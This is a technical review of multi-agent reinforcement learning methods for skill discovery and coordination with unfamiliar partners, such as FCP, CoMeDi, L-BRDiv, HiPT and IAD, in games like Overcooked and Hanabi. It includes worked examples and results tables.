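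In the last experiment, the agents had to catch a faster prey that moved at random. The researchers took the MASD skill with the highest initial reward and continued training it on the task. When the only reward was for hitting the prey, these agents averaged about 700 points, compared with 450 for agents that started from random weights. This shows that the earlier training helped, but it doesn't show whether the penalty helped, because the researchers didn't test skills trained without it.

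### The penalty also discourages division of labour

Two cooks can get the maximum score on MASD's objective without cooking anything. Suppose they face in random directions, but always the same way as each other under one skill and opposite ways under the other. An observer can then identify the skill from both cooks together but not from either one alone, which is what the objective rewards.

| How the two skills differ | Information from both cooks (nats) | Average information from one cook (nats) | MASD score with β = 1 |
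|---|---|---|---|
| The cooks face the same way or opposite ways | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| One cook faces left or right, and the other ignores the skill | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| One cook works by the onions and the other by the plates, or the reverse | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both cooks walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The last two pairs of skills would matter most to the team, but they score zero because each cook's position or direction alone reveals the skill. With β at 0.5 they would score 0.347, half the score of the useless pattern. MASD can stop one agent from doing all the signalling, but trivial differences can remain in the relation between the agents.

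### Team skills and individual skills

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Skill Discovery*, do not penalise individual differences. Their method, HMASD, gives the team a skill Z and each agent its own skill zᵢ. Every k steps, a central coordinator reads the global state and all the agents' observations. It picks the team skill, then assigns individual skills one agent at a time, taking earlier assignments into account so that agents can take complementary roles. Each agent then acts on its own observation oᵢ and its own skill. Its reward is

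rᵢ = λₑr + λ_D ln q_D(Z|s) + λ_d ln q_d(zᵢ|oᵢ,Z),

where r is the task reward and the λs are weights. The other two terms reward the team for making Z recognisable and the agent for making zᵢ recognisable.

HMASD learned the intended kinds of skills in a small game called Alice_and_Bob. Two agents must collect a red and a blue diamond, and an agent can take a diamond only while the other stands on the button of the same colour. HMASD learned one team skill for each diamond and four individual skills, one for reaching each button and diamond. In this game, the coordinator received the task reward but the agents' low-level policies did not.

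In Overcooked, the task reward had a weight of 100, while the other two terms had weights of at most 1. HMASD averaged 236 points in Cramped Room, or about 12 soups per game, while two methods that reward exploration delivered almost none. In Coordination Ring, HMASD averaged only 80 points, and the results varied widely between runs. Yang and colleagues found that in the successful Overcooked runs, every skill performed well by itself, which makes it less clear that combining different skills caused the high scores.

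The method did worse at finding useful skills in larger environments. Yang and colleagues tested it on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of game units fights an enemy team, and rewarded only victories. Of the 50 individual skills, 12 helped the team. In many of the others, units explored parts of the map with no enemies, which made the skills easy to recognise but did not help win the battle.

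### Extracting patterns from recorded games

A team skill in HMASD always involves the whole team, but sometimes only two or three agents need to cooperate. *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* (Chen, Lan and Aggarwal, 2024) introduces VO-MASD, a method for finding the skills of these smaller groups in recordings of trained teams. VO-MASD divides each recording into segments of five steps. One network compresses what each agent does in a segment into a short code, and another sorts the agents into groups. Each group's codes are replaced with the nearest entry in a learned list of joint skills. A decoder then predicts the agents' recorded actions from their observations and the skill.

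VO-MASD keeps a difference between skills if it helps to reproduce the recorded behaviour of trained agents, rather than using a discriminator to reward skills for being recognisable. This makes arbitrary poses less likely, but the recordings must already contain good teamwork.

Chen and colleagues used their method, VO-MASD, to learn skills from StarCraft battles with three or five marines on each side, then applied those skills in battles with seven or ten. The team received a reward only for eliminating every enemy. Two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, won 0% of battles, and HMASD also failed, while teams with VO-MASD's skills learned to win. However, VO-MASD started with recordings of agents that had already mastered the smaller battles, which the other methods did not have. The paper also describes a harder map as unseen, although under 5% of the skill data came from that map.

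Another variant split the joint skills into individual pieces and let each agent choose its own. It consistently beat one version of VO-MASD that kept the joint skills whole, but a second version that also kept them whole did best in the hardest battles. The joint skills were therefore useful to learn from, but the agents did not always need to use them as fixed units.

### Options based on how closely agents align

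Steleac, Sridharan and Abel (2026), in *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery*, instead describe a team by how far its members are from being in the same state. They define the Fermat state as the state with the smallest total distance to all the agents:

d_F(s¹,…,sᴺ) = min_s Σᵢ d(sⁱ,s).

Suppose three agents stand at positions 1, 4 and 10 in a corridor. The Fermat state is position 4, and their total distance from it is 3 + 0 + 6 = 9. If all three move five places to the right, the total is still 9, because it depends only on the agents' relative positions. The method estimates distance in steps and keeps a separate value for each feature, such as horizontal position, direction or held item.

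Steleac and colleagues recorded 500,000 random transitions and built a network linking each team arrangement to those that followed it. They calculated eigenvectors of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links. Each eigenvector, e, gives every arrangement a number, and for the first few eigenvectors these numbers change gradually from one end of the network to the other. When the team moves from arrangement s to s′, it receives a reward of e(s′) − e(s), so it learns to move towards higher numbers. Reversing the sign of the reward gives a second skill, so 20 eigenvectors produced 40 skills in Overcooked. In a simple grid, the first two skills lined the agents up along one axis or the other.

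The researchers added these skills to the actions available to a basic learning algorithm. In Overcooked, adding the first ten skills notably increased deliveries. With all 40, the algorithm beat the methods without skills in Counter Circuit, but an algorithm called VDN did better in Forced Coordination. The skills also helped in a foraging game, where two were enough for the largest gain. That game suited the method unusually well because all four agents had to gather at an apple to collect it.

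### What would work with an unfamiliar partner

All four methods train or control the team together, and none of the experiments pairs agents from different training runs, as cross-play does. A joint skill could fail that test in the bit game. Suppose two teams separately learn the matching pattern, both agents in each team can see both bits, and the labels mean the same thing in both teams. In the first team, agent 1 always keeps its bit and agent 2 flips its bit when necessary. In the second, the roles are reversed. If agent 1 from the first team is paired with agent 2 from the second, both keep their bits, so bits that start out different never match.

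Each team earns 0.693 nats. If agent 1 from the second team is paired with agent 2 from the first, both agents flip whenever the bits need to change, which leaves unchanged whether the bits match. In the other mixed pair, neither agent ever flips. The skill has no effect on the result in either case, and the mutual information falls to zero.

An agent that flips its bit when necessary would still earn the full 0.693 nats with a new partner that never flipped its own, even if that partner had never received a skill label. A joint skill can therefore work with a new partner when one agent can see what the other is doing, predict its next action and make the whole adjustment itself.

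By that standard, some parts of these methods look more reusable than others. HMASD's individual skills need only the agent's own observation and label, so an agent paired with a stranger could still go to the blue button, but the coordinator could not assign the stranger to the blue diamond. VO-MASD's separate pieces should also be easier to reuse than its joint skills, since an agent can choose a piece without controlling its teammates.

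Steleac and colleagues' measure of alignment could also work in Overcooked, because an agent there can see its partner's position and held item. The skills would have to change, because every agent must vote for a skill before it starts, and a partner that doesn't know the skills cannot vote. An agent would have to learn to change the alignment through its own movements.

Even without skill labels, results with strangers can vary widely. Gessler and colleagues found that the average cross-play score in Counter Circuit was low, but some pairs kept their high scores while others failed completely. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) suggests that avoiding arbitrary conventions may not be enough, and that partners may also need a shared signal during the game. Its method lets agents use each other's focus of attention for this. MASD's skill label is also a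 shared signal, but a stranger would not receive it or know what it meant.

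## Diversity among training partners

An agent cannot give an unfamiliar partner a skill label, but it can practise beforehand with many different partners. The diversity is then among the partners rather than among the agent's own skills. This approach has a similar weakness to DIAYN's objective, because two partners can behave in recognisably different ways and still need exactly the same help.

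### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). They trained 32 partners by self-play, changing only the random seed, and saved a copy of each before training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end of training. They then froze all 96 copies and trained a new agent to earn as much reward as possible with partners drawn at random from them.

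Partners trained from different seeds learn different conventions, such as which way two cooks step when they meet head-on. The older copies add different levels of skill. In games of 540 steps, averaged over five kitchens, the FCP agent made 10.6 deliveries with a human proxy and 8.6 with untrained partners. When the pool contained only fully trained partners, these fell to 4.7 and 1.0. Varying the partners' network designs recovered part of this loss, but it didn't help when the older copies were in the pool.

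FCP also scored highest in games with 114 people, who preferred it to the other agents. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people often stood still, which fully trained agents rarely do. An agent that has practised with half-trained partners has already encountered similar behaviour.

The FCP agent is a single policy with a memory and no skill labels, and it adapts to its partner during the game. Loo and colleagues later gave explicit skills to an agent trained with a similar population. But FCP depends on chance to produce different conventions, and Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners. They suggest adding an objective that encourages diversity, and cite DIAYN as one example.

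### A reward for different partners

Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, added such an objective. Their method, TrajeDi, trains n partners by self-play and, at the same time, one agent that has to play well with all of them. It also rewards the partners for having a high Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P₁,…,Pₙ) = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P̄).

Here Pᵢ is the probability distribution over the games that partner i produces, and P̄ is the average of all n distributions. The divergence is zero if every partner plays the same way.

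The divergence equals the mutual information I(Z;τ), where Z is the number of a partner chosen at random and τ is the record of a whole game. It therefore has the same kind of upper limit as DIAYN's objective, here ln n, and a trivial difference between partners can be enough to reach it.

Lupu and colleagues note that near-identical policies could satisfy the objective by differing in a single action in a long game. To address this, they use a parameter, γ, that controls how much of the game counts when the program compares the partners at each step. If two partners differ at exactly one step of a 400-step game, they get the full 0.693 nats with γ at 1, but only 0.0017 with γ at 0, because the program then compares each action separately. Partners that take a trivially different action at every step can still get the full amount, even with γ at 0.

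The first test was a game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and they score if the two match. Most rows have their own matching column, but rows 1 and 2 both match column 1. Agents from different training runs scored perfectly together when trained with the diversity reward, but only slightly better than chance when trained without it.

To earn the diversity reward, the two partners in each pool have to choose differently, but the shared agent can score with both only if one reply suits them both. Rows 1 and 2 meet both conditions, so every run converged on column 1. TrajeDi succeeded here by finding partners that differ but need the same response. This result is ideal if separately trained agents have to settle on one convention, but it does not prepare an agent for partners who follow a different one.

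### When a difference between partners matters

Suppose a kitchen works best when one cook brings onions and the other cooks and serves. The table shows how many soups an agent makes in each role with three possible partners. (The numbers are invented.)

| Agent's role | Partner A: cooks, walks clockwise | Partner B: cooks, walks anticlockwise | Partner C: brings onions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring onions | 8 | 8 | 2 |
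| Cook and serve | 3 | 3 | 8 |

A pool of A and B has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.693 nats, because the direction of walking identifies the partner. A pool of A and C has the same divergence. But an agent trained with A and B needs to learn only to bring onions, and it will make two soups with C. An agent trained with A and C has to learn both roles, and can make eight soups with any of the three partners if it recognises what its partner is doing.

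The difference between two partners is *partner-relevant* if the best way to play with one is not the best way to play with the other. Its size is how much the team loses when the agent has to use the same role with both. If A and C are equally likely, the better single role is to cook and serve, which averages 5.5 soups. Choosing the better role for each partner gives 8, so the size of the difference is 2.5 soups. The team loses nothing when the agent uses the same role with A and B.

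This depends on the kitchen as well as the partners. In the narrow loop of Coordination Ring, A and B might need different responses too.

In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) tested ADAP, a method that rewards partners for having different action probabilities, in a small game called Blind Bandits. Many sequences of moves in the game lead to one payoff, and players using any of them are compatible. Only one sequence leads to a second payoff, and it is incompatible with the rest. ADAP typically filled the pool with partners that used variations on the first solution, because there were more of them.

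### Any-Play: giving the skill label to the partner

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, adapted DIAYN's reward to create varied partners. They train two players together. The "specializer" receives a random label z at the start of each game, while the "accommodator" does not. Both receive the reward

r = r_task + λ ln q(z|o),

where o is what the accommodator observes and λ is a weight. The discriminator q uses the accommodator's memory of the game. The specializer learns to play in several recognisable styles, and the accommodator learns to recognise and work with them. After training, only the accommodator plays with strangers, so the final agent has no skill label.

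Unlike DIAYN alone, the task reward discourages styles that don't score. But it doesn't distinguish the pair A and B from the pair A and C, because the partners in both pairs can make eight soups with the right teammate and reveal their labels perfectly.

Lucas and Allen first tried Any-Play on a guessing game. Player 1 sees a cat or a dog and can send a 0 or a 1, give up five points to lift a curtain that hides the animal from Player 2, or leave. Player 2 gains ten points for naming the animal and loses ten for a wrong guess. Self-play agents invent a code, such as 1 for "cat", which fails with a new partner who uses the opposite code. Lifting the curtain earns a net five points with any partner.

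With four labels, all ten separately trained agents were compatible. Player 1 had four possible actions and used them to signal its label, so its messages revealed nothing about the animal, and Player 2 learned to rely only on the lifted curtain. The extra reward solved the problem by occupying the channel that the agents would otherwise have used for a code. This depended on having the right number of labels, and some pairs still failed with two, three, five or six.

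Any-Play also helped in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Lucas and Allen added Any-Play to an algorithm called SAD, with 16 or 64 labels depending on the network. SAD's average score with agents from other algorithms rose from 7.3 to 10.3 out of a possible 25.

### Partners that fail with one another

A more direct approach is to measure whether partners are interchangeable. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, introduced LIPO, which trains each pair of agents to score well together but badly with members of other pairs. They prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar, so a low score between pairs is evidence that their policies differ. LIPO found more solutions than the methods they compared it with, and agents trained with its populations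 were more robust in a multi-recipe version of Overcooked.

In the invented kitchen, an onion-bringer who trained with A also makes eight soups with B, so adding B gains nothing. An onion-bringer makes two soups with C, and a cook makes three with A, an average of 2.5. If the objective is a pair's own score minus its score with the other pair, B adds 8 − 8 = 0 and C adds 8 − 2.5 = 5.5.

The agents can cheat, however. Suppose a new pair divides the work as before, but its first cook begins by leaving a plate in an odd place, which the second cook has learned to pick up. If the plate stays there, the first cook can tell that its partner is a stranger and does nothing for the rest of the game. The pair still makes almost eight soups together and none with anyone else, so it scores nearly 8, more than the 5.5 for a real difference. Sarkar and colleagues call this signal a "handshake". Much like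 one of DIAYN's poses, it identifies the policy without contributing to the soup. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023) also found that training for incompatibility produced policies that simply detected whether they were playing with their usual partner.

Sarkar and colleagues designed CoMeDi to prevent this. It adds conventions to the pool one at a time, and trains the nth convention, πₙ, to maximise

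J(πₙ,πₙ) − αJ(πₙ,π*) + βJ_M(πₙ,π*).

J is the expected task reward, and π* is the existing convention that works best with the new one. The first term rewards success with the usual partner, and the second penalises success with π*. The third, J_M, is the reward from "mixed-play", which works as follows:

1. The program picks a random moment in the game.
2. Until then, it chooses each action from either ordinary self-play or a game with π*. The agents do not learn from this part.
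3. From then on, the usual partners play together and learn from the normal task reward.

A missed handshake no longer proves that the partner is a stranger. The usual partner may take over in the next step, and an agent that has stopped working will then lose reward.

Sarkar and colleagues tested this on Balance Beam, in which two players on a line of five positions try to land on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so it is an obvious form of sabotage. The table shows how the second convention changed with the weight on mixed-play.

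| Weight on mixed-play, β | Score with usual partner (maximum 2) | Games with first convention in which a player stepped off | Games with first convention that were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0% | 24% |

Even a small weight stopped the sabotage, but too large a weight made the second convention more like the first, so a designer still has to tune the weight.

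The researchers then trained one agent on a pool of eight conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 without mixed-play, 2.24 with ADAP and 2.08 with self-play. An expert human partner averaged 3.25.

To see which conventions people followed, the researchers trained a classifier on situations from these games. Of the situations it could assign to one convention with more than 50% probability, half belonged to the first convention, ordinary self-play, 25% to the third and 15% to the eighth. Three of the eight conventions hardly appeared. No one kept to one convention throughout. The final agent had no explicit skill to select, but it had learned by imitating all eight conventions and could change its behaviour within a game.

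### Partners that need different responses

Two partners can need different responses without being completely incompatible. Rahman, Cui and Stone based their method, L-BRDiv, on this distinction in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. A minimum coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner and no unnecessary policies. In the invented kitchen, this set has two policies, bringing onions and cooking, although there are three partners.

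Rahman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which each player picks one of three actions:

| Agent's action | Partner picks 1 | Partner picks 2 | Partner picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Each action is the best response to a partner who picks the same one, so a complete pool needs all three. Suppose the objective adds up the three pairs' own scores and subtracts α times the scores when partners from different pairs play together. A pool of actions 1, 2 and 3 gets 22 − 16α, while a pool of 1, 2 and a second copy of 2 gets 22 − 12α. For any positive α, the pool with the duplicate scores higher than the complete one, because action 3 works moderately well with every partner.

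L-BRDiv avoids this by requiring each response πᵢ to suit its own partner pᵢ better than any other combination does:

J(πᵢ,pᵢ) ≥ J(πⱼ,pᵢ) + τ and J(πᵢ,pᵢ) ≥ J(πᵢ,pⱼ) + τ, for every j ≠ i,

where τ is a small positive number. Action 3 passes, since 6 is more than 4. A second copy of 2 fails, because 6 is not more than 6. The program gives each requirement its own weight and adjusts the weights during training, so nobody has to choose a single α.

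L-BRDiv consistently found all three responses in this game, while LIPO and the earlier BRDiv found only two. In a foraging task with six possible orders for collecting objects, L-BRDiv found five orders in each of three training runs and four in the other. BRDiv did slightly better in a task with completely incompatible conventions, which suit its objective.

The second requirement can make L-BRDiv leave out half-trained partners, which FCP's results suggest are among the most useful to practise with. If a half-trained partner needs an agent who can do every job alone, that agent will probably earn even more with a skilled partner, so the pair breaks the rule. L-BRDiv also doesn't prevent sabotage, which Rahman and colleagues deliberately allow in principle because a real teammate might behave that way.

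Of all these methods, L-BRDiv gives the clearest guide to how many explicit skills an agent might need, which is one for each distinct best response rather than one for each recognisable partner. L-BRDiv itself trains a separate agent with a memory to play with the finished pool of partners, instead of using the best responses as skills.

### New ways to create partners

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, do without a pretrained pool. Their method, UPD, makes partners from the learning agent itself:

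π_partner = επ_random + (1 − ε)π_agent.

The program picks ε at random between 0 and 1, so a partner can range from a copy of the agent to a purely random player. Some partners also have a lasting preference for certain actions, such as standing still. The program plays several games with each candidate and keeps the ones whose scores vary most, on the theory that the agent learns most from partners it sometimes succeeds with.

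Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested UPD on the five standard kitchens with unfamiliar partners, including hand-written agents and partners trained with BRDiv to be incompatible. UPD averaged 94.4 points. E3T, an earlier method with a fixed ε, averaged 76.8. MEP, a population method, averaged 67.8, and FCP averaged 45.2. Without the selection step, UPD still averaged 90.0, so most of its advantage came from the wider range of partners.

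Variable scores don't necessarily mean that a partner needs a different response, because a partner who acts at random may produce good and bad games whatever the agent does. Mixing in random actions also seems more likely to produce clumsy versions of the agent than skilled partners who follow another convention. Even so, UPD earned higher scores than the other methods in games with people. The 2026 version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* also reports strong results in a foraging game. UPD uses no skill labels for either player.

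*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* creates skilled partners by penalising them for entering certain states. For example, a partner may have to complete the task while avoiding one of several destinations. Each partner receives a list of its blocked states, which works rather like a skill label with a known meaning. The final agent never sees this list and trains with a mixture of blocked partners and copies of itself.

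This worked very well in a game where four agents must reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, and two agents that choose the same one both lose out, so these differences matter to an agent's partners. Agents from different training runs averaged 957 points together, compared with 236 for FCP and 128 for MEP. Agents from all three methods scored at least 960 with their usual partners.

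Blocking a floor tile in a kitchen might only change a partner's route, as with A and B. Blocking the place where a cook picks up plates could matter much more, because the other cook would have to fetch them. But the method gradually avoids blocks that greatly reduce the expected score. By the end of training, it selects a block that lowers the expected score by two points about one-seventh as often as one that doesn't lower it. This keeps partners competent, but may remove some of the partners who most need help.

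Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchen as well as the partner. They build on *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Coordination*, in which Jha et al. trained agents across many computer-generated kitchens and found that they played better with people. Zhang and colleagues train a population this way, save copies at different stages of training as in FCP, and train a new agent with that population across the same range of kitchens.

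The new agent also learns to predict the next state. To do this well, it has to anticipate its partner, and its internal representation came to reflect the partner's skill level. Removing the prediction task lowered its scores with new partners.

In a foraging game with unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar goal positions, Jha's approach scored about half as much as the combined method. In Overcooked, 73 people played with six agents in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The combined method had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored highest, ahead of FCP, MEP and CoMeDi, which had. Its agent learns a description of its partner from experience, so it can adapt without a fixed set of skills. None of these studies tests whether adding explicit skills to the same agent, with the same partners, would improve it.

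### What cross-play between seeds measures

Many of these results are cross-play scores between agents trained with different random seeds. Hu and colleagues, who devised the lever game, described cross-play as "a cheap proxy" for coordination with people. Lucas and Allen's Hanabi results show that this proxy can be misleading.

| Algorithm | With its training partner | With another seed | With other algorithms |
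|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| The same, with Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to assume that its partner's earlier moves were random, which prevents the two from developing secret codes. Every run converges on the same policy, so agents trained with different seeds coordinate perfectly with each other, but they don't learn to work with partners who play differently.

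The scores in the last column depend on which algorithms the researchers include as partners. Most of the agents in this pool shared components with SAD, which may have put Off-Belief Learning at a disadvantage. When Lucas and Allen used only three older algorithms as partners, neither agent did well. Off-Belief Learning scored 1.0 and the Any-Play agent scored 7.4.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, defend the seed test for the narrower purpose of checking whether agents will coordinate when two teams agree on an algorithm but write their own code. They made 22 versions of Hu and colleagues' Other-Play algorithm, changing details such as the learning rate and the network. They kept the 11 that played well with their own partners and trained eight agents with each. In Yokai, a cooperative game with hidden information, agents averaged 4.89 with others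 from the same version and 4.85 with those from different versions.

That is good evidence that partners trained from different seeds can stand in for partners trained with different code, at least for this algorithm and game. It doesn't address partners who use another algorithm, and the researchers excluded weak players before testing. A high score also doesn't require a method designed for unfamiliar partners. *Entropy is all you need for Inter-Seed Cross-Play in Hanabi* (2025) found that ordinary training settings, including how strongly the algorithm encourages random actions, greatly affected scores between seeds. It also describes simple games where encouraging more randomness was not enough.

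People can differ from the training partners in ways that neither test includes. Lucas and Allen cite an earlier Hanabi experiment in which human players strongly preferred another teammate to an agent that scored very well with partners trained by the same algorithm from different seeds. MIT Lincoln Laboratory acknowledges that the researchers did not test Any-Play with people, so its better results with other algorithms don't show how well it would work with human partners.

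## HiPT and IAD: rewarding distinct actions for each skill

Loo and colleagues used Hierarchical Population Training (HiPT) to give an agent explicit skills. Each skill is meant to be a best response to one kind of partner, and a manager switches between the skills.

### How HiPT works

HiPT trains with a varied pool of partners built from 16 self-play agents. Loo and colleagues counted two partners as having the same play style if they scored about as well together as each did with a copy of itself. They used this measure to set the number of skills at five for Forced Coordination, six for Counter Circuit and four for each of the other kitchens.

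Each skill runs for a random number of steps between 20 and 40. The manager and controller share most of one network, including a recurrent layer. They train together for a billion steps with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in each update.

This procedure does not assign skills to play styles. The controller learns only from the task reward, so a skill becomes a best response only if the manager keeps using it with partners it suits. Loo and colleagues suggest the skill label could be used to identify a partner's style, but they leave this for future work.

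The random durations come from HiPPO, a single-agent method that Li, Florensa and colleagues developed for simulated robots in *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They avoided a learned stopping rule because such rules need extra, hard-to-tune penalties to prevent skill collapse. Without one, HiPT can be stuck with the wrong skill for 40 steps, a tenth of a game.

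HiPPO also gives a technical reason for wanting distinct skills. Its formula for training both levels together is an approximation that assumes the actions taken under one skill have a probability below some small ε under every other skill. The error is of order nHε^(p−1), where n is the number of skills, H the length of the game and p the number of steps for which a skill runs. Even with ε at 0.5, ε^(p−1) is only about two in a million if each skill runs for 20 steps. But the assumption fails whenever several skills need the same action, such as walking down the same corridor.

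### The influence reward

To encourage distinct skills, HiPT gives the manager an extra reward at each step:

r_inf = KL( π_lo(a|s,z) ‖ Σ_z′ π_hi(z′|s) π_lo(a|s,z′) ).

The first distribution is how the controller acts under the chosen skill. The second is how it acts on average over all the skills, weighted by the manager's probability of choosing each one. The reward is zero if the chosen skill makes no difference to the controller's actions.

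Suppose there are two equally likely skills and two actions, turning left and turning right. Skill 1 turns left 90% of the time, and skill 2 turns right 90% of the time. The average is an even split, so the reward under either skill is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 nats.

The table shows how the reward changes with the skills and with the manager's habits.

| Skill 1 turns left | Skill 2 turns left | Manager picks skill 1 | Reward under skill 1 | Reward under skill 2 | Average reward |
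|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 | Never used | 0 |

In the last two rows, the skills are as distinct as possible, but the reward falls as the manager becomes more predictable. The manager can't directly change how the controller acts, but it can raise its own reward by choosing skills whose actions are already distinct and by choosing rarely chosen skills more often, since a rare skill earns 2.303 nats when a common one earns 0.105.

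The manager's full reward is the task reward plus w times the influence reward, averaged over the steps for which the skill runs. The weight w starts at 1,000 and falls steadily to 1 by the end of training. With four equally likely skills, the influence reward can average at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per step. HiPT's score of about 175 in Cramped Room is 0.44 points per step, so the influence reward could dominate the manager's reward for almost all of training.

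This discourages the manager from settling on one skill, even when that skill is right for the partner, but it may help early in training. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that when both levels train together, the manager avoids bad skills, so those skills get no reward signal to improve. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) describes a similar problem with learned stopping rules, in which only the best current skill gets updated until it dominates the task. Rewarding the manager for using neglected skills should give those skills more practice.

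### What the reward added

Loo and colleagues trained a second version of HiPT without the influence reward. They also used the same partners to train an FCP agent, which has no skills. The table gives average scores with unfamiliar self-play partners and with a human proxy.

| Kitchen | Self-play partners: FCP | HiPT without influence reward | Full HiPT | Human proxy: FCP | HiPT without influence reward | Full HiPT |
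|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 172.5 | 174.6 | 174.7 | 148 | 155 | 157 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 256.7 | 255.6 | 266.9 | 262 | 238 | 267 |
| Coordination Ring | 116.6 | 106.3 | 128.5 | 121 | 130 | 149 |
| Forced Coordination | 69.4 | 80.4 | 75.6 | 44 | 36 | 51 |
| Counter Circuit | 65.6 | 55.0 | 106.5 | 39 | 21 | 48 |

The influence reward raised the score in nine of the ten comparisons. It made almost no difference in Cramped Room but roughly doubled the scores in Counter Circuit. Without it, HiPT beat FCP in only four comparisons, so a manager and several skills did not give a consistent advantage on their own. Loo and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between training runs, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

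HiPT also received extra rewards during training, except in Forced Coordination. It earned three points for each onion it picked up or put in a pot, and lost 20 when its partner delivered a soup. The penalty cancelled the team's reward for that delivery, so HiPT gained nothing by leaving the serving to its partner. Loo and colleagues found that these rewards encouraged it to learn every job. They do not say whether FCP received the same rewards, so the rewards may also explain some of HiPT's lead.

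In the human study, 72 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom described themselves as very experienced with video games, each played ten pairs of games. Each pair used the same kitchen with two different agents, and players then said which agent they preferred without knowing which was which. HiPT averaged 19 points more than FCP, or nearly one extra soup per game, and 64 more than an agent trained with a model that imitated human play. Both differences were statistically significant, and players preferred HiPT overall. The study did not include HiPT without the influence reward, so it didn't measure how much that reward helped with people.

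### Moving the reward to the controller

Ahmad and colleagues, who designed both IAD and PASD, argue that HiPT risks skill collapse because its controller trains only on the task reward. IAD, short for Intrinsic Action Disentanglement, pays the same KL term to the controller instead:

r_controller = r_task + w × KL.

The weight w falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.05 during training, and the manager receives only the task reward. The controller can now increase its reward directly by acting differently under each skill.

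The KL reward comes from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), which rewarded one agent when its actions changed what another agent did. In one game, an agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so another agent could tell from its movement that there was an apple out of view. HiPT and IAD apply the same formula within a single agent.

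| Method | What has the influence | What it influences | What receives the KL reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | One agent's action | Another agent's actions | The influencing agent |
| HiPT | The manager's choice of skill | Its own controller's actions | The manager |
| IAD | The manager's choice of skill | Its own controller's actions | The controller |

Moving the reward also removes a safeguard against responding to unhelpful skill labels. In another experiment by Jaques and colleagues, agents could send each other messages. The policy for sending messages earned the influence reward, but the policy for moving learned only from the game's reward. An agent could therefore ignore messages, and the researchers expected it to respond only to useful ones. Similarly, HiPT's controller gains nothing by responding to a skill label that doesn't help the team, but IAD's controller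 earns a reward for responding whether or not the response is useful.

IAD also learns when to end a skill, so the agent can react to a change in its partner without waiting up to 40 steps. A common rule for training the stopping function, from *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016), makes a skill more likely to stop when it is doing worse than the alternatives. IAD's published pseudocode instead updates the stopping function with the manager's "advantage", an estimate of how much better a choice turned out than expected. With a standard PPO update, this would make recent decisions to stop or continue more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one, so a bad skill would not necessarily end sooner.

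### The opposite of DIAYN's penalty

If the average weights each skill by its probability, the mean KL over skills and states is I(A;Z|S), which DIAYN subtracts in its objective and IAD adds to the controller's reward. DIAYN therefore favours random actions within each skill, while IAD favours predictable actions that differ between skills.

DIAYN penalises distinct actions because they may have no effect on the world. VALOR, the method introduced in *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), makes a similar choice. Its network predicts the skill from the agent's whole trajectory except the actions. Achiam and colleagues argue that the agent could otherwise signal its skill through actions alone and ignore its environment.

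The next table applies both measures to a single step in Overcooked, with two equally likely skills and perfect discrimination.

| How the two skills differ | Information in the action (nats) | Information in the state (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| With empty hands at an empty counter, the cook presses "interact" or stands still | 0.693 | 0 |
| In a corner, the cook turns towards one counter or the other | 0.693 | 0.693 |
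| The cook has left an onion at one end of a counter or the other, and now acts the same way under both skills | 0 | 0.693 |
| In Coordination Ring, the cook walks clockwise or anticlockwise | 0.693 | 0.693 |

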